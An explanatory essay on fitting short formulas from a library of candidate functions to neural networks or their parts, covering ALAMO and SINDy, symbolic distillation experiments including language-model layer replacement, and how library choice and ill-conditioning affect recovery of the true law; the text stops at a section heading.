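# Short formulas as stand-ins for neural networks: choosing a few terms from a library of candidate functions

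## What a sparse formula for a neural network is

A sparse formula for a neural network is a short mathematical expression that approximates the output of the network, or of one part of it. "Sparse" means it uses only a few terms from a longer list of candidates. People want such formulas because trained networks are hard to understand. A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which there may be a few hundred or many billions, and training sets them without producing a description of what they compute together. A person can work through a three-term formula by hand, differentiate it, or see what happens when an input doubles.

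The method requires the network to be a function, and a trained network is one because it turns numbers into numbers and always gives the same output for the same input. This is also true of language models, which take in text as numbers and return a score for each possible next piece of text. The randomness in their answers comes from a later sampling step. An analyst can also fit a formula to a single layer, which researchers call symbolic distillation.

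### The formula and its parts

The analyst begins by writing down a library, a fixed list of p candidate functions θ₁, θ₂, …, θₚ. The formula is a weighted sum of them,

g(x) = ξ₁θ₁(x) + ξ₂θ₂(x) + … + ξₚθₚ(x),

in which at most k of the coefficients ξ₁, …, ξₚ differ from zero. The number k is the sparsity. The library functions with non-zero coefficients form the support, and each of them together with its coefficient is a term. Because g stands in for the network, its usual name is the surrogate.

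For example, when a capacitor discharges through a resistor, its voltage V changes at the rate −V/(RC), where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation in its tutorial. If RC is 2 seconds, the rate is −0.5V. A small network could learn to predict this rate from voltages between 0 and 5, and a library for it might hold five functions: 1, V, V², V³ and sin V. If the fitted formula is g(V) = −0.5V, the coefficients are (0, −0.5, 0, 0, 0), the support is V alone, and k is 1.

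Least squares gives the coefficients once the support is known, so the hard part is choosing the support. A library of p functions has 2ᵖ possible supports, which is 32 for five functions and about 7 × 10¹⁹ for 66. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) explains that finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

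One way to choose the terms is mixed-integer optimisation, in which some variables may take only whole values. Each library function gets a variable that is 1 when its term is in the formula and 0 when it is not, while the coefficients may take any value. A solver that runs to completion proves that no other set of the same number of library functions fits the sample better. This is called exact selection. Heuristic selection uses faster methods that do not provide this proof, such as repeatedly deleting terms with small coefficients.

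Symbolic regression is the broader task of finding a formula that fits data when the formula's form is not fixed in advance. Many symbolic regression programs use no library. They build expressions from operators such as +, × and exp, then mutate and recombine the better ones. Most of the network experiments described below used this kind of free search. They are still relevant to library methods because their comparisons concern the finished formula, regardless of how it was found.

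### Target law, network function, surrogate

It is easy to slide from "the formula fits" to "the network has learned the law". Three functions need separate names to prevent this:

- The target law, f*, is the unknown function that generated the data on which the network was trained.
- The network function, f̂, is what the trained network, or the chosen part of it, computes.
- The surrogate, g, is the short formula fitted to the network function.

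Fidelity is how closely g matches f̂ on stated inputs. Recovery is agreement between g and f*, in form and in coefficients.

The circuit shows how these come apart. The target law is −0.5V. Suppose that training left the network computing −0.4V − 0.02V² between 0 and 5 volts. That is a decent predictor: its error never exceeds 0.125, on a quantity that runs from 0 to −2.5. With two terms allowed, a good selection method returns −0.4V − 0.02V² exactly. Fidelity is then perfect and recovery has failed, since the circuit has no quadratic term. With one term allowed, least squares over evenly spread voltages gives −0.475V, which fits the network less well but has the right form and a coefficient only 5 per cent too small. At 20 volts, far outside the range, the law gives −10, the one-term formula −9.5 and the two-term formula −16. (Fewer terms helped here because the law happens to be simpler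 than the network's version of it. Nothing guarantees that in general.)

The example illustrates a general bound. Let δ be the root-mean-square distance between the network function and the target law, and let ε be the root-mean-square distance between the surrogate and the network function, on the same inputs. By the triangle inequality, the surrogate's distance from the law lies between |δ − ε| and δ + ε. When ε is near zero, the surrogate therefore has almost the same error as the network, and fitting it more closely to the network cannot remove that error.

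A formula can also be numerically close to the law without recovering it, because its form can still be wrong. Wilson and Sahinidis (2017), in *The ALAMO approach to machine learning*, give a clear example, though it doesn't involve a network. In a chemical reaction where A turns into B and B into C, the concentration of B over time is a multiple of exp(−0.42t) − exp(−0.97t). Their program used 20 sampled points and a library of 23 functions: powers of t in half steps from −5 to 5, log t and exp t. It returned a sum of five powers, t, t², t²·⁵, t³ and t³·⁵. They report that the library is sufficient for a perfect representation of the curve. Yet the library contains neither of the law's two exponentials, and the formula has a different form from the law. Over time the true concentration falls towards zero, while any sum of positive powers of t eventually grows without limit. This is function-class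 mismatch, which means that no small combination of library functions equals the function sought. The mismatch may not matter to an engineer who needs the concentration of B only over the sampled period.

The gap between network function and law can be much wider for a real network than in the circuit. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's laws, so the target law was known. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet and ran symbolic regression on the forces it predicted. The resulting law of gravitation was nonsensical, and it changed depending on which slice of data they applied the model to.

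The formula describes the network after the extra training, which is not quite the function that predicted the orbits, and a poor fit to the predicted forces could also produce a strange law. But Vafa and colleagues also have evidence that uses no formulas. They repeatedly adapted the transformer to small synthetic datasets consistent with Newtonian mechanics and found that its extrapolations followed the Newtonian state (relative positions, velocities and masses) only weakly. This model seems to have learned to predict orbits accurately without learning Newton's law.

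A surrogate can also predict new cases better than the network it came from. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) trained a network on one trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard set of three equations with chaotic behaviour, and replaced its central part with formulas. The network did best on the training trajectory, but the formulas had substantially lower error averaged over 200 new trajectories. The formulas still differed from the true Lorenz equations, partly because the network had learned the system in arbitrary coordinates and partly because it had not captured the dynamics exactly. Comparing only the symbols in the formulas and the true equations would overstate the failure, since the same law looks different in different coordinates. On the new trajectories, high fidelity to the network would have meant copying its mistakes.

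### Replacing, describing, recovering

So a formula can be good for one purpose and useless for another. Someone who wants a faster or smaller system needs the formula to do the network's job, whether or not anyone can understand it. The right test is to put the formula in place of the part it imitates and measure how well the whole system performs (a substitution test), along with the time or memory saved. Tan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Replacing part of one layer with formulas freed 158 MB of memory and made text generation 2.4 per cent faster, but it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts held-out text, by 0.444.

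A formula that describes what a network does should also reproduce the network's errors. Tan and colleagues also had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, another small language model, multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and fitted a formula to its answers. The selected formula was x₁ · (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)), where plain multiplication would be x₀x₁. For nearly all three-digit x₀, the extra part is less than one per cent of the product. They interpret such additions as systematic errors of the model. That is possible, but a sine can appear simply because the search included sines and the errors oscillate, and a good fit does not show that the model computes anything like a sine. Plain x₀x₁ was also a candidate, but under their rule for balancing accuracy against length, the longer formula was selected. Someone looking for the law of multiplication would have preferred x₀x₁, but the extra part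 is what is interesting in a description of the model, provided it holds up on fresh inputs.

More generally, Vidal and Ferry warn that after-the-fact explanations of a model, surrogates among them, can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

The most ambitious aim is to recover the law that the network learned, which is tested by comparing the formula with the law itself. This is simple when the experimenters wrote the law into a simulator. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained networks on simulated particles and used symbolic regression to extract known force laws from them. Their networks suited the problem because they had a separate component for the interaction between each pair of particles, which probably explains much of the difference between their results and those from the orbit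 transformer.

Cranmer and colleagues also fitted a new formula for the concentration of dark matter in a cosmological simulation, where no exact formula was known to check it against. Such a formula can only be tested by how well it predicts data that neither it nor the network was fitted to, and good predictions support a candidate law without establishing it. They report that their formulas generalised to unfamiliar data better than the network did. However, after inserting the formulas, they refitted the constants to the original data. The final formulas therefore took their form from the network and their coefficients partly from the data, so their success does not only reflect what the network had learned.

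Nearly all this evidence comes from simulated physics. The results on language models concern two small ones.

### Origins in ALAMO and SINDy

The library method began in chemical engineering, before it was used on neural networks. Engineers who design a plant often have a simulator that is slow and contains no equations that an optimiser can use. *Learning surrogate models for simulation‐based optimization* (Cozad, Sahinidis and Miller, 2014) describes ALAMO (Automated Learning of Algebraic Models), which learns an algebraic model from simulations or experiments. ALAMO transforms the inputs in many ways, uses integer programming to choose the best subset of the transformed inputs, and then samples the simulator again where the model seems to be wrong.

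The lecture slides *The ALAMO approach to machine learning* (Sahinidis, 2017) work through the example of a reactor that captures carbon dioxide. The candidate model for the share of the gas removed had 66 functions, too many to use in the design problem for the whole plant, so the program had to find a few that were adequate. Sahinidis lists neural networks among the models that are accurate but complex, and ALAMO was an alternative to them rather than a way to interpret them.

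The other origin is in physics and applied mathematics. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced SINDy, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, in a 2015 preprint, *Discovering governing equations from data*, and then in a similarly titled 2016 journal article. SINDy takes measurements of a changing system, computes the rate of change of each variable, and expresses that rate as a sparse sum over a library of functions, such as polynomials and trigonometric functions. Its main assumption is that only a few terms govern the system. To avoid a brute-force search over supports, Brunton and colleagues used a heuristic. They solve by least squares, set every coefficient below a threshold to zero, solve again with the remaining terms, and repeat until the support stops changing. They applied SINDy to simulated data from the Lorenz system and from fluid flow past an obstacle.

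ALAMO and SINDy differed in their goals as well as their algorithms. ALAMO's users wanted a usable stand-in for a simulator, while SINDy's users wanted the governing equations. A formula for a neural network can serve either goal, and most of the tools for finding one come from these two traditions.

### Fitting a network and fitting measurements

Replacing the simulator or the laboratory with a trained network mostly makes the problem easier. The analyst can run a network on any input of the right shape, as often as needed, while measurements are limited to what somebody collected. A network is therefore closer to ALAMO's simulator than to SINDy's sensor readings, and it usually takes far less computation to run than a plant simulation.

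Measurement noise also matters less when the formula is fitted to a network. SINDy needs rates of change, and computing these from noisy readings magnifies the noise. In an example from Li and colleagues, a noise wave of amplitude A and frequency ω in the data becomes a wave of amplitude Aω in the derivative. With A = 0.01 and ω = 100, the derivative is off by as much as 1. A network adds no measurement noise to its outputs, and software can differentiate most networks to within rounding error.

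A formula may miss a measurement because of instrument error, but a network's output has no measurement noise. Any mismatch with the network therefore arises because the formula has too few terms or the wrong ones, or because the library lacks the right function. The absence of noise also weakens the usual statistical rules for choosing the number of terms. The criteria that Wilson and Sahinidis review, such as the Bayesian information criterion, rest on the assumption that the leftover errors are normally distributed noise around zero, but the gap between a formula and a noiseless network is the same on every run.

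The drawback is that the network's function comes between the formula and the target law. Measurements come from the law plus noise, so more and better measurements can bring a formula closer to the law, provided the library can express it. Querying the network more often adds no information about the law beyond what the network learned in training. The problem is worse when the network is queried outside the range of its training data. The circuit network, trained on 0 to 5 volts, will still return a noiseless, repeatable number for an input of 50 volts. A formula fitted to such numbers may describe the network very well, but no observation of the circuit supports them.

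## Choosing which part of the network to fit and sampling it

The analyst must first decide whether the formula should imitate the whole network over all its inputs, the whole network near one particular input, or one internal part. This choice determines how many variables the formula must handle and which inputs are worth sampling.

A formula for the whole network describes everything it does, and finding one is feasible when there are few inputs. Tan and colleagues did this for the temperature of a rod, which depends only on position x and time t. They trained a small network on ten temperatures, with a penalty for violating the heat equation, then queried it at 5,000 random points and searched for a formula. They obtained sin(3.144x) · exp(−1.981t), where the exact solution is sin(πx) · exp(−1.974t). The network's predictions at the 5,000 points were good only because of the penalty.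 An identical network trained without it predicted much worse. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this approach unless the analyst restricts them, as Tan and colleagues did when they treated Llama as a function of the two numbers in a fixed arithmetic question.

A complicated function is often simple near a single input, since any smooth curve looks straight at close range. A formula fitted there is useful for explaining one decision, such as the refusal of a loan, but it doesn't show how the network behaves elsewhere.

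An internal part may compute a simpler function than the whole network, and a formula fitted to that part can replace it in the network. But the part's inputs and outputs have no names or units, and the formula explains only that step of the computation.

### Sampling a function that has no noise

In all three cases, the analyst can draw as many noiseless data points from the network as they want, but very few are enough when the library contains the right functions. For example, the circuit network imagined earlier computes −0.4V − 0.02V², which is −0.42 at 1 volt and −2.5 at 5 volts. An analyst who has settled on the terms V and V² can solve for both coefficients exactly from these two points.

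If the formula can't match the network exactly, the approximation error that remains won't average out over a larger sample. With a large sample, least squares in effect minimises

∫ (f̂(x) − g(x))² q(x) dx,

where q(x) is the density with which the analyst samples inputs around x. In an experiment, circumstances largely fix q. With a network the analyst chooses it, and the choice decides which errors count. The table gives the best formula of the form "coefficient times V" for the circuit network under three choices of q.

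| Voltages sampled evenly | Best one-term formula | Error at 1 volt | Error at 5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.415V | 0.005 | 0.425 |
| 0 to 5 | −0.475V | 0.055 | 0.125 |
| 4 to 5 | −0.491V | 0.071 | 0.046 |

The network is the same in every row, and each formula is optimal for its own sample. Someone who runs the circuit below 1 volt should use the first formula. In general, if a formula will replace the network, the sample should resemble the inputs the formula will receive in use, but if the goal is to find the target law, the sample should stay within the range of the training data.

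The use of squared error also determines which errors count, and *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods* (Fernandez and Li, 2026) describes a case where it was the wrong choice. The network in that paper computes how probable a choice and response time are under a four-parameter psychological model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary and then decides. Researchers estimate a person's parameters by finding the values that make the observed responses most probable, so a formula that replaces the network must peak at the right parameter values, but its height there hardly matters.

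A formula that Fernandez and Li found by minimising squared error gave poor parameter estimates. In a test on 60 simulated subjects, its estimates fell at the limits of the allowed range for 85 per cent of subjects for the starting point and 53 per cent for the boundary. They then added a term to the search that favoured formulas that peaked near the true parameter values. One of the best formulas from this second search had a squared error of 1.05, about twice the median among all their candidates, but on 90 new subjects its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.90 or better for every parameter. Two other formulas had a squared error of only 0.27, but their lowest correlations were 0.81 and 0.84.

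A network also supplies derivatives. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, use these to model machines such as an industrial robot. Their network outputs a mass matrix and a potential energy, which software differentiates to obtain forces. A separate part outputs friction that always opposes motion and vanishes at rest, so it can't absorb forces that come from the energy. They then fit formulas to the separate parts with a procedure based on SINDy, one of the few uses of a library method on a trained network.

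However, an exact derivative of the network may not be close to the derivative of the law. As Cranmer and colleagues point out, many networks use the ReLU activation function, which makes their output piecewise linear. The slope is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces, and the second derivative is zero almost everywhere, however smooth the law is.

### Recording, fitting and substituting a part

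Tan and colleagues released a software package, SymTorch, that makes a routine out of fitting an internal part:

1. The analyst wraps the chosen part and runs the network on sample data. SymTorch records what enters the part and what leaves it.
2. A symbolic regression program called PySR searches for formulas that turn the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs, with a separate search for each output number. It returns the best formula it has found at each length.
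3. The analyst picks one of these, or accepts the program's choice, and SymTorch puts it in place of the part. The original part drops out of the computation, which is where any saving in time and memory comes from.
4. Training can continue with the formula held fixed, so that the rest of the network adapts to its errors.

PySR searches without a library, and its default operators are addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials. A library method could replace it in the second step without changes to the other steps, because it needs only pairs of inputs and outputs. It might not find the same formulas.

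For an internal part, the sample data in the first step determine q. The analyst could feed in arbitrary numbers instead, but the rest of the network might never produce most of them, so the formula's accuracy on those numbers would be of no use.

In the Lorenz experiment, the fourth step, further training of the layers around the formulas, removed about 40 per cent of the error that the formulas had added. On a held-out stretch of the trajectory used for training, the mean squared error was 8.18 with the original network, 15.65 with formulas in place of its central part, and 12.66 after the further training. Because this step changes the surrounding layers, comparing the result with the original network no longer tests the formulas alone.

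### Networks that separate the forces

Symbolic distillation has worked best on graph networks. In a graph network, a small network called the message function takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The messages arriving at a particle add up, and a second small network, the node function, turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since a particle's acceleration is the sum of the pairwise forces on it divided by its mass. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) looked for laws in graph networks trained on gravitating bodies and a hanging string, and Cranmer and colleagues extended the work a year later to springs, electric charges and other forces.

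This layout makes the search far smaller. Suppose the acceleration has the form a(Σb), where b is the effect of one neighbour and a acts on the total, and there are N candidate formulas for each. With only the accelerations, an analyst can't test a candidate for b without also guessing a, so there are N² pairs to test. A trained graph network supplies the messages, so the analyst can test candidates for b against the messages and candidates for a against the node function, which takes 2N tests. Cranmer and colleagues use N = 10⁹ as an illustration, which reduces the search from 10¹⁸ tests to 2 × 10⁹. At a million tests per second, the time falls from about 32,000 years to 33 minutes.

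The saving is real only if the messages contain the forces in a readable form. In theory, they should when a message has as many numbers as the force has components. If we ignore mass and assume that the network predicts perfectly, the node function must turn a single neighbour's message into that neighbour's force, and the sum of several neighbours' messages into the sum of their forces. A continuous function that does this is linear in the message, and it can be inverted because messages and forces have the same number of components. Each message is therefore a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotation. With 100 numbers per message, the function can't be inverted, and the network can spread the force across all of them.

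Cranmer and colleagues checked this by fitting the true force components to the most variable message components. With 100 numbers per message, the linear fit explained less than 4 per cent of the variance in each of eight simulations. With only two or three numbers, matching the dimension of the simulated space, it explained at least 94 per cent. A third version kept 100 numbers but penalised large ones, which pushes most of them towards zero. It worked nearly as well for springs and gravity-like forces and failed completely for electric charges, with less than half a per cent explained. (Their text nevertheless describes the messages of all the constrained versions as highly correlated with the forces.)

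Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four forces in two dimensions, giving eight message components to find formulas for. With two-number messages, they obtained the correct form for all eight, though some formulas contained only one of the force's two directions. With 100-number messages, they obtained it for four, and both spring formulas among these were missing the same direction. The two kinds of network predicted accelerations about equally well, except on the spring system, where the one with two-number messages was more accurate, so the difference in formulas was hard to detect from predictive accuracy. They also obtained the correct form for all eight by starting with 100 numbers and masking the least variable ones during training. They present this as a way to avoid needing to know the right dimension in advance, although as they describe it, the masking stops at the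 system's own dimension.

Even the successful formulas depended on which part of the calculation each part of the network had learned. For two of the forces, the mass of the particle being pulled was missing from the messages because the message function had learned accelerations, in which that mass cancels. The node function only had to output their sum. The network would make the same predictions if the message function computed forces and the node function divided their sum by the mass, so training doesn't favour that version, the one a physicist would write down.

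In the dark-matter study, Cranmer and colleagues obtained a formula with an average error of 0.0882, against 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. They also repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the dark-matter clumps. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the excluded clumps, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

All this assumes that someone knows a suitable layout. In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) search for a layout automatically, train the best candidate, and then fit a sparse formula to each output of each internal function. They fit these formulas with SISSO, which generates a large pool of candidate terms and selects a few, so it is closer to library selection than PySR is. Finally, they refit all the coefficients together to the property they want to predict, much as in the dark-matter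 study.

Yao and colleagues found short formulas for parts of the network, but the combined formula was still long. Their most accurate version for the energy with which molecules stick to metal surfaces retained 1,912 coefficients and linear correction terms. A sparser version retained 801, with an error of 0.27 electronvolts instead of 0.23. They had to prune much further to get a formula a person could read.

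### Fitting near one input

The main choice in fitting a local formula is how to sample inputs. LIME, a widely used technique, perturbs the chosen input at random, runs the network on the perturbed copies, and fits a linear formula. SLIME, which Fong and Motani proposed in 2025 and which SymTorch includes, searches for a non-linear formula and adds real data to the sample. It takes the J data points nearest to the chosen input x₀ and can add synthetic points from a bell curve around x₀ with half the neighbours' variance. The size of the neighbourhood therefore depends on J. In the squared error, each real neighbour has the same fixed weight, while a synthetic point z has weight exp(−‖x₀ − z‖²/σ²), which falls with distance from x₀.

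The SymTorch tutorial *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)* gives the defaults as ten neighbours and no synthetic points, which is very little data for a free search. Its worked example uses 50 neighbours and 10,000 synthetic points to describe a network that separates two interleaved spirals, labelled 0 and 1. The search returned a slightly curved boundary with no error. But the best constant formula was 0.9994, so inputs from the other spiral made up only about 0.06 per cent of the weighted sample, and the shape of the boundary depends on those few points. A larger neighbourhood would have given them more influence but would also have made the function harder to fit. In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues argue that a suitable size is hard to define and that a single size is inadequate.

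Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight standard datasets, at five inputs each. On the two tasks where the network predicts a quantity (the strength of concrete and Californian house prices), SLIME matched the network more closely at all ten inputs, but some of its fits were still poor. The researchers scored the fits by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and negative for one worse than predicting the neighbourhood's average. R² was negative at four of the ten inputs for SLIME and at nine for LIME, whose lowest score was −74.

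Scores that low point to a problem with the comparison. On the points it was fitted to, a least-squares linear fit with a constant term can't do worse than predicting the average, so LIME must have been fitted to quite different points from those used in the test. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings but tested both methods on the neighbourhood they had defined for SLIME. Part of SLIME's advantage therefore probably comes from sampling the neighbourhood used for the test, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of non-linear formulas.

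In the six classification tasks, SLIME usually came closer than LIME to the network's probabilities at the chosen input. Tan and colleagues say that SLIME outperforms LIME on all their measures, but in their detailed results it has a worse average cross-entropy on the Adult census dataset (3.72, compared with 0.69 for LIME). The gap is mostly due to one input, because cross-entropy heavily penalises confident errors. *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, by Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, also builds non-linear local explanations, using regression splines, which are simple pieces joined together.

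### Replacing layers of a language model

The single replacement in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct described earlier was the first step of a larger experiment by Tan and colleagues. Each of the model's 28 layers contains a block that takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. That is far too many variables for a formula search, so the researchers compressed the data with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the numbers vary most. They kept 32 components of the input and 8 of the output, and fitted eight formulas in 32 variables for each block, using 6,000 samples recorded on Wikipedia text. They then replaced the blocks in order, starting with those whose removal did the least harm.

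One control removed the blocks without replacing them. The other compressed the inputs and outputs in the same way but still ran the original block in between, to measure the effect of compression alone. The table gives the increase in perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text, from a starting value of about 10.8, and the gain in text units processed per second.

| Blocks replaced | Formulas | Compression only | Blocks removed | Speed gain with formulas |
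|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% |

Early in the paper, Tan and colleagues write that the formulas and compression alone perform almost the same at most points, and conclude that compression is the bottleneck. In the results section, they write that the formulas are clearly better. The data support the first description for one to three blocks and the second from four blocks on.

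A formula can do better than the block it imitates. This may be because the control feeds the original block an input rebuilt from 32 numbers, unlike the inputs it was trained on, and passes the resulting errors on to the next compressed block. With seven or more blocks, the control does worse than removing the blocks altogether, so it is no longer a sensible measure of how much compression harms performance. The evidence that compression is the bottleneck therefore comes from the first few replacements.

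Those replacements were also an easy test, because removing the first block raised perplexity by only 0.565. The formulas recovered 0.121 of that, or about a fifth. The method failed badly in the model's second layer, where compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982. Tested one layer at a time, the formulas beat compression alone in 14 of the 28 layers.

Tan and colleagues also claim that with one to seven blocks replaced, no comparable open model beats the modified model on both speed and perplexity. Their own measurements support this only for up to four blocks. With five replaced, the modified Qwen has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes about 5,300 tokens per second, while the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity and processes about 6,050.

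## Building the library of candidate functions

After sampling the network, the analyst chooses which candidate functions to include in the library. The method can only return formulas built from these functions.

The simplest candidates are powers, sines and cosines, exponentials, logarithms and reciprocals of a single input. Products and ratios such as x₁x₂ and x₁/x₂ let the formula represent interactions between inputs, and the subject matter may suggest other functions. Each function must be defined at every sampled input, which rules out log x for an internal part of a network whose values can be negative. The analyst evaluates each function at each sampled input and puts the results in a table with one row per sample and one column per function.

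Polynomial libraries grow quickly. With d variables and a total degree of at most q, the number of terms, including the constant 1, is

C(d + q, q) = (d + q)! / (d! q!).

A library of all polynomial terms in d variables up to degree q has C(d + q, q) candidates, because each term corresponds to one way of dividing q units of degree among the d variables and one extra slot for unused units. *Automatic Differentiation to Simultaneously Identify Nonlinear Dynamics and Extract Noise Probability Distributions* (Kaheman, Brunton and Kutz, 2020) uses a library of this kind for a weather-like system with six variables. Up to degree three, the library has C(9, 3) = 84 candidates. Going up to degree five would give C(11, 5) = 462 candidates and about 1.7 × 10¹¹ ways to choose five of them. Trying every choice would take about two days at a million per second.

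Six variables is few for part of a language model. Tan and colleagues used 32 compressed inputs for each block of Qwen, which would give 6,545 polynomial terms up to degree three and 435,897 up to degree five. Without compression, the block's 1,536 inputs would give 1.18 million terms up to degree two.

### Complete, small and mixed libraries

Polynomials of every degree form a complete library, meaning they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as required (the Weierstrass approximation theorem). Sines and cosines at all whole-number multiples of a base frequency can do the same if the base period is longer than the range. But a library on a computer must be finite, and the theorem doesn't limit the number of terms needed.

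The number of terms needed can be very large. Two ReLU units in a network compute |x| exactly, but the best polynomial approximation to |x| between −1 and 1 has a maximum error of about 0.28 divided by its degree. An error of 0.001 therefore takes a degree of about 280, or about 141 terms. Smooth functions need far fewer. *PySINDy* (de Silva, Champion and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software package for SINDy, recommends polynomials when the analyst knows little about the system, because the Taylor series of smooth functions converge quickly. It suggests starting with linear terms and adding quadratic and cubic ones as needed. If the law is a sine, though, the result will be the first few terms of x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …, which a reader may not recognise as a sine.

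Domain knowledge can make the library much smaller. For a drone with four propellers, mechanics already gives most of the equations of motion, including terms such as g sin θ, where θ is the pitch angle, and products of two rotation rates. Li and colleagues put these functions in the library and use SINDy to find the unknown forces and moments. The choice of variables also affects how simple the formula is. In their example of a pendulum filmed by a camera, the law is a single sine of the angle, but it is more complicated in the horizontal and vertical positions that the tracking software records.

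A small library chosen from domain knowledge gives readable formulas because the terms already have a meaning, but it may lack a function that appears in the law being modeled. For an internal part of a language model, such knowledge is rarely available.

A large library can mix polynomials, trigonometric functions and anything else that seems plausible. Basiri and Nicholson (2026) note in *AutoSINDy* that leaving out a function can make the method fail, but that an exhaustive library contains strongly correlated functions, which make the coefficients unstable. For example, a library with the functions 1, sin²x and cos 2x allows two formulas for the same function, because 2 sin²x = 1 − cos 2x. More often, the functions differ but have nearly the same values on the sample.

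### Columns that the data cannot tell apart

Suppose the library holds only x and sin x, and the analyst samples the network at x = 0.1 and x = 0.2. At these inputs sin x is 0.0998 and 0.1987, almost equal to x. If the network returns exactly 0.1 and 0.2, the only solution is 1·x + 0·sin x. If it returns 0.201 at the second input, an error of 0.5%, the solution becomes 2.00x − 1.00 sin x.

Two candidate functions can be hard to tell apart when the inputs cover only a narrow range. On inputs spread evenly from −π to π, x and sin x have a correlation of 0.78, but from −0.2 to 0.2 it is above 0.99999. The variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), measures how much this overlap increases the variance of a fitted coefficient. R² is the share of the variance in one function's values that a linear combination of the other functions can reproduce. For x and sin x, the factor is 2.6 on the wide range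 and about 330,000 on the narrow one.

The condition number measures the problem for a whole library. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest effect that a combination of coefficients of a given size can have on the formula's outputs. A library with a large condition number is ill-conditioned, which means small changes in the outputs can cause large changes in the coefficients. For x and sin x, scaled to equal size, the ratio is 2.8 on the wide range and about 1,100 on the narrow one. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for the square of this ratio, by which values below 100 are harmless and values above 1,000 indicate a problem. The squares here are 8 and 1.3 million.

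Exact outputs gave the right answer in the example, but a noiseless network can still lead to the wrong formula, because the half-per-cent error could be the network's own departure from the law. In that case 2x − sin x correctly describes the network on the sample, while the law is x. The two formulas differ by less than 0.002 for inputs up to 0.2 and by more than 3 at π. Correlated columns therefore do little harm to fidelity on the sampled range, but they can prevent recovery of the law.

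*Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning* (Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan, 2026) reports an example in which SINDy was given simulated, noise-free data on one prey species and two predators. The true equation for the prey has four terms: x₁, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁x₃. With a library of polynomials up to degree three, SINDy returned 0.119x₁³ − 0.273x₁²x₃, which contains none of them. The condition number of the missing and wrong terms together was about 800,000. Across the paper's examples, the wrong terms tended to correlate strongly with the true terms they replaced. The paper doesn't compare selection methods, so SINDy's estimated derivatives and its rule for deleting small coefficients may have contributed to these failures.

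Their second system, a chemical reaction network, shows how the data can make columns exactly dependent. Two of the concentrations, x₂ and x₃, change at equal and opposite rates, so their sum is a constant c, and x₂x₃ = cx₃ − x₃² throughout the data. The true equation for x₂ contains x₃, but SINDy selected x₂x₃ and x₃² instead. More data from that experiment could not distinguish the two formulas, because x₂ and x₃ never vary independently.

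Feng and colleagues generated new data by starting many short simulations from points spread over the whole space, and used polynomials designed to be uncorrelated on such a sample. Legendre polynomials, for instance, are uncorrelated when the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. SINDy recovered every equation in both systems with the new sample and polynomials up to degree five. The same polynomials had given no consistent benefit on the original data.

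An analyst whose network has only a few inputs can also vary them independently with little effort, as long as the sample stays within the range of the training data. This is harder for an internal part of a network, because its recorded inputs may be linked, as the two concentrations were, and varying them independently would produce combinations that never occur when the whole network runs. Switching from ordinary powers to Legendre polynomials also changes which functions count as simple, since x³ is one term in ordinary powers but needs two Legendre terms.

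Another remedy is to prune the library. Basiri and Nicholson sort the candidates from simplest to most complex and accept each one only if its correlation with every function already accepted is below a limit. On the narrow range above, this would keep x and discard sin x. The formula would fit almost as well on that range, but a search of the pruned library could no longer recover a law that contains the sine. *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (2025) also reports that pruning improves conditioning but reduces what the library can express. Feng and colleagues object that each candidate may stand for a particular mechanism, so correlation alone is a poor reason to remove it.

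Checking columns in pairs can also miss a dependency among three of them, such as x₃, x₂x₃ and x₃². The variance inflation factor can detect such a dependency, but Basiri and Nicholson mostly used pairwise correlations, which took less computation and gave competitive results.

Conditioning alone doesn't determine whether a method recovers the correct equation. *Discovering PDEs equivariant under rigid motions* (2026) reports strong correlations in every combination of equation and library it tested, even without noise, but conditioning was not the main factor in recovery. The particular terms in the library played a significant role.

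### Scaling and centring the columns

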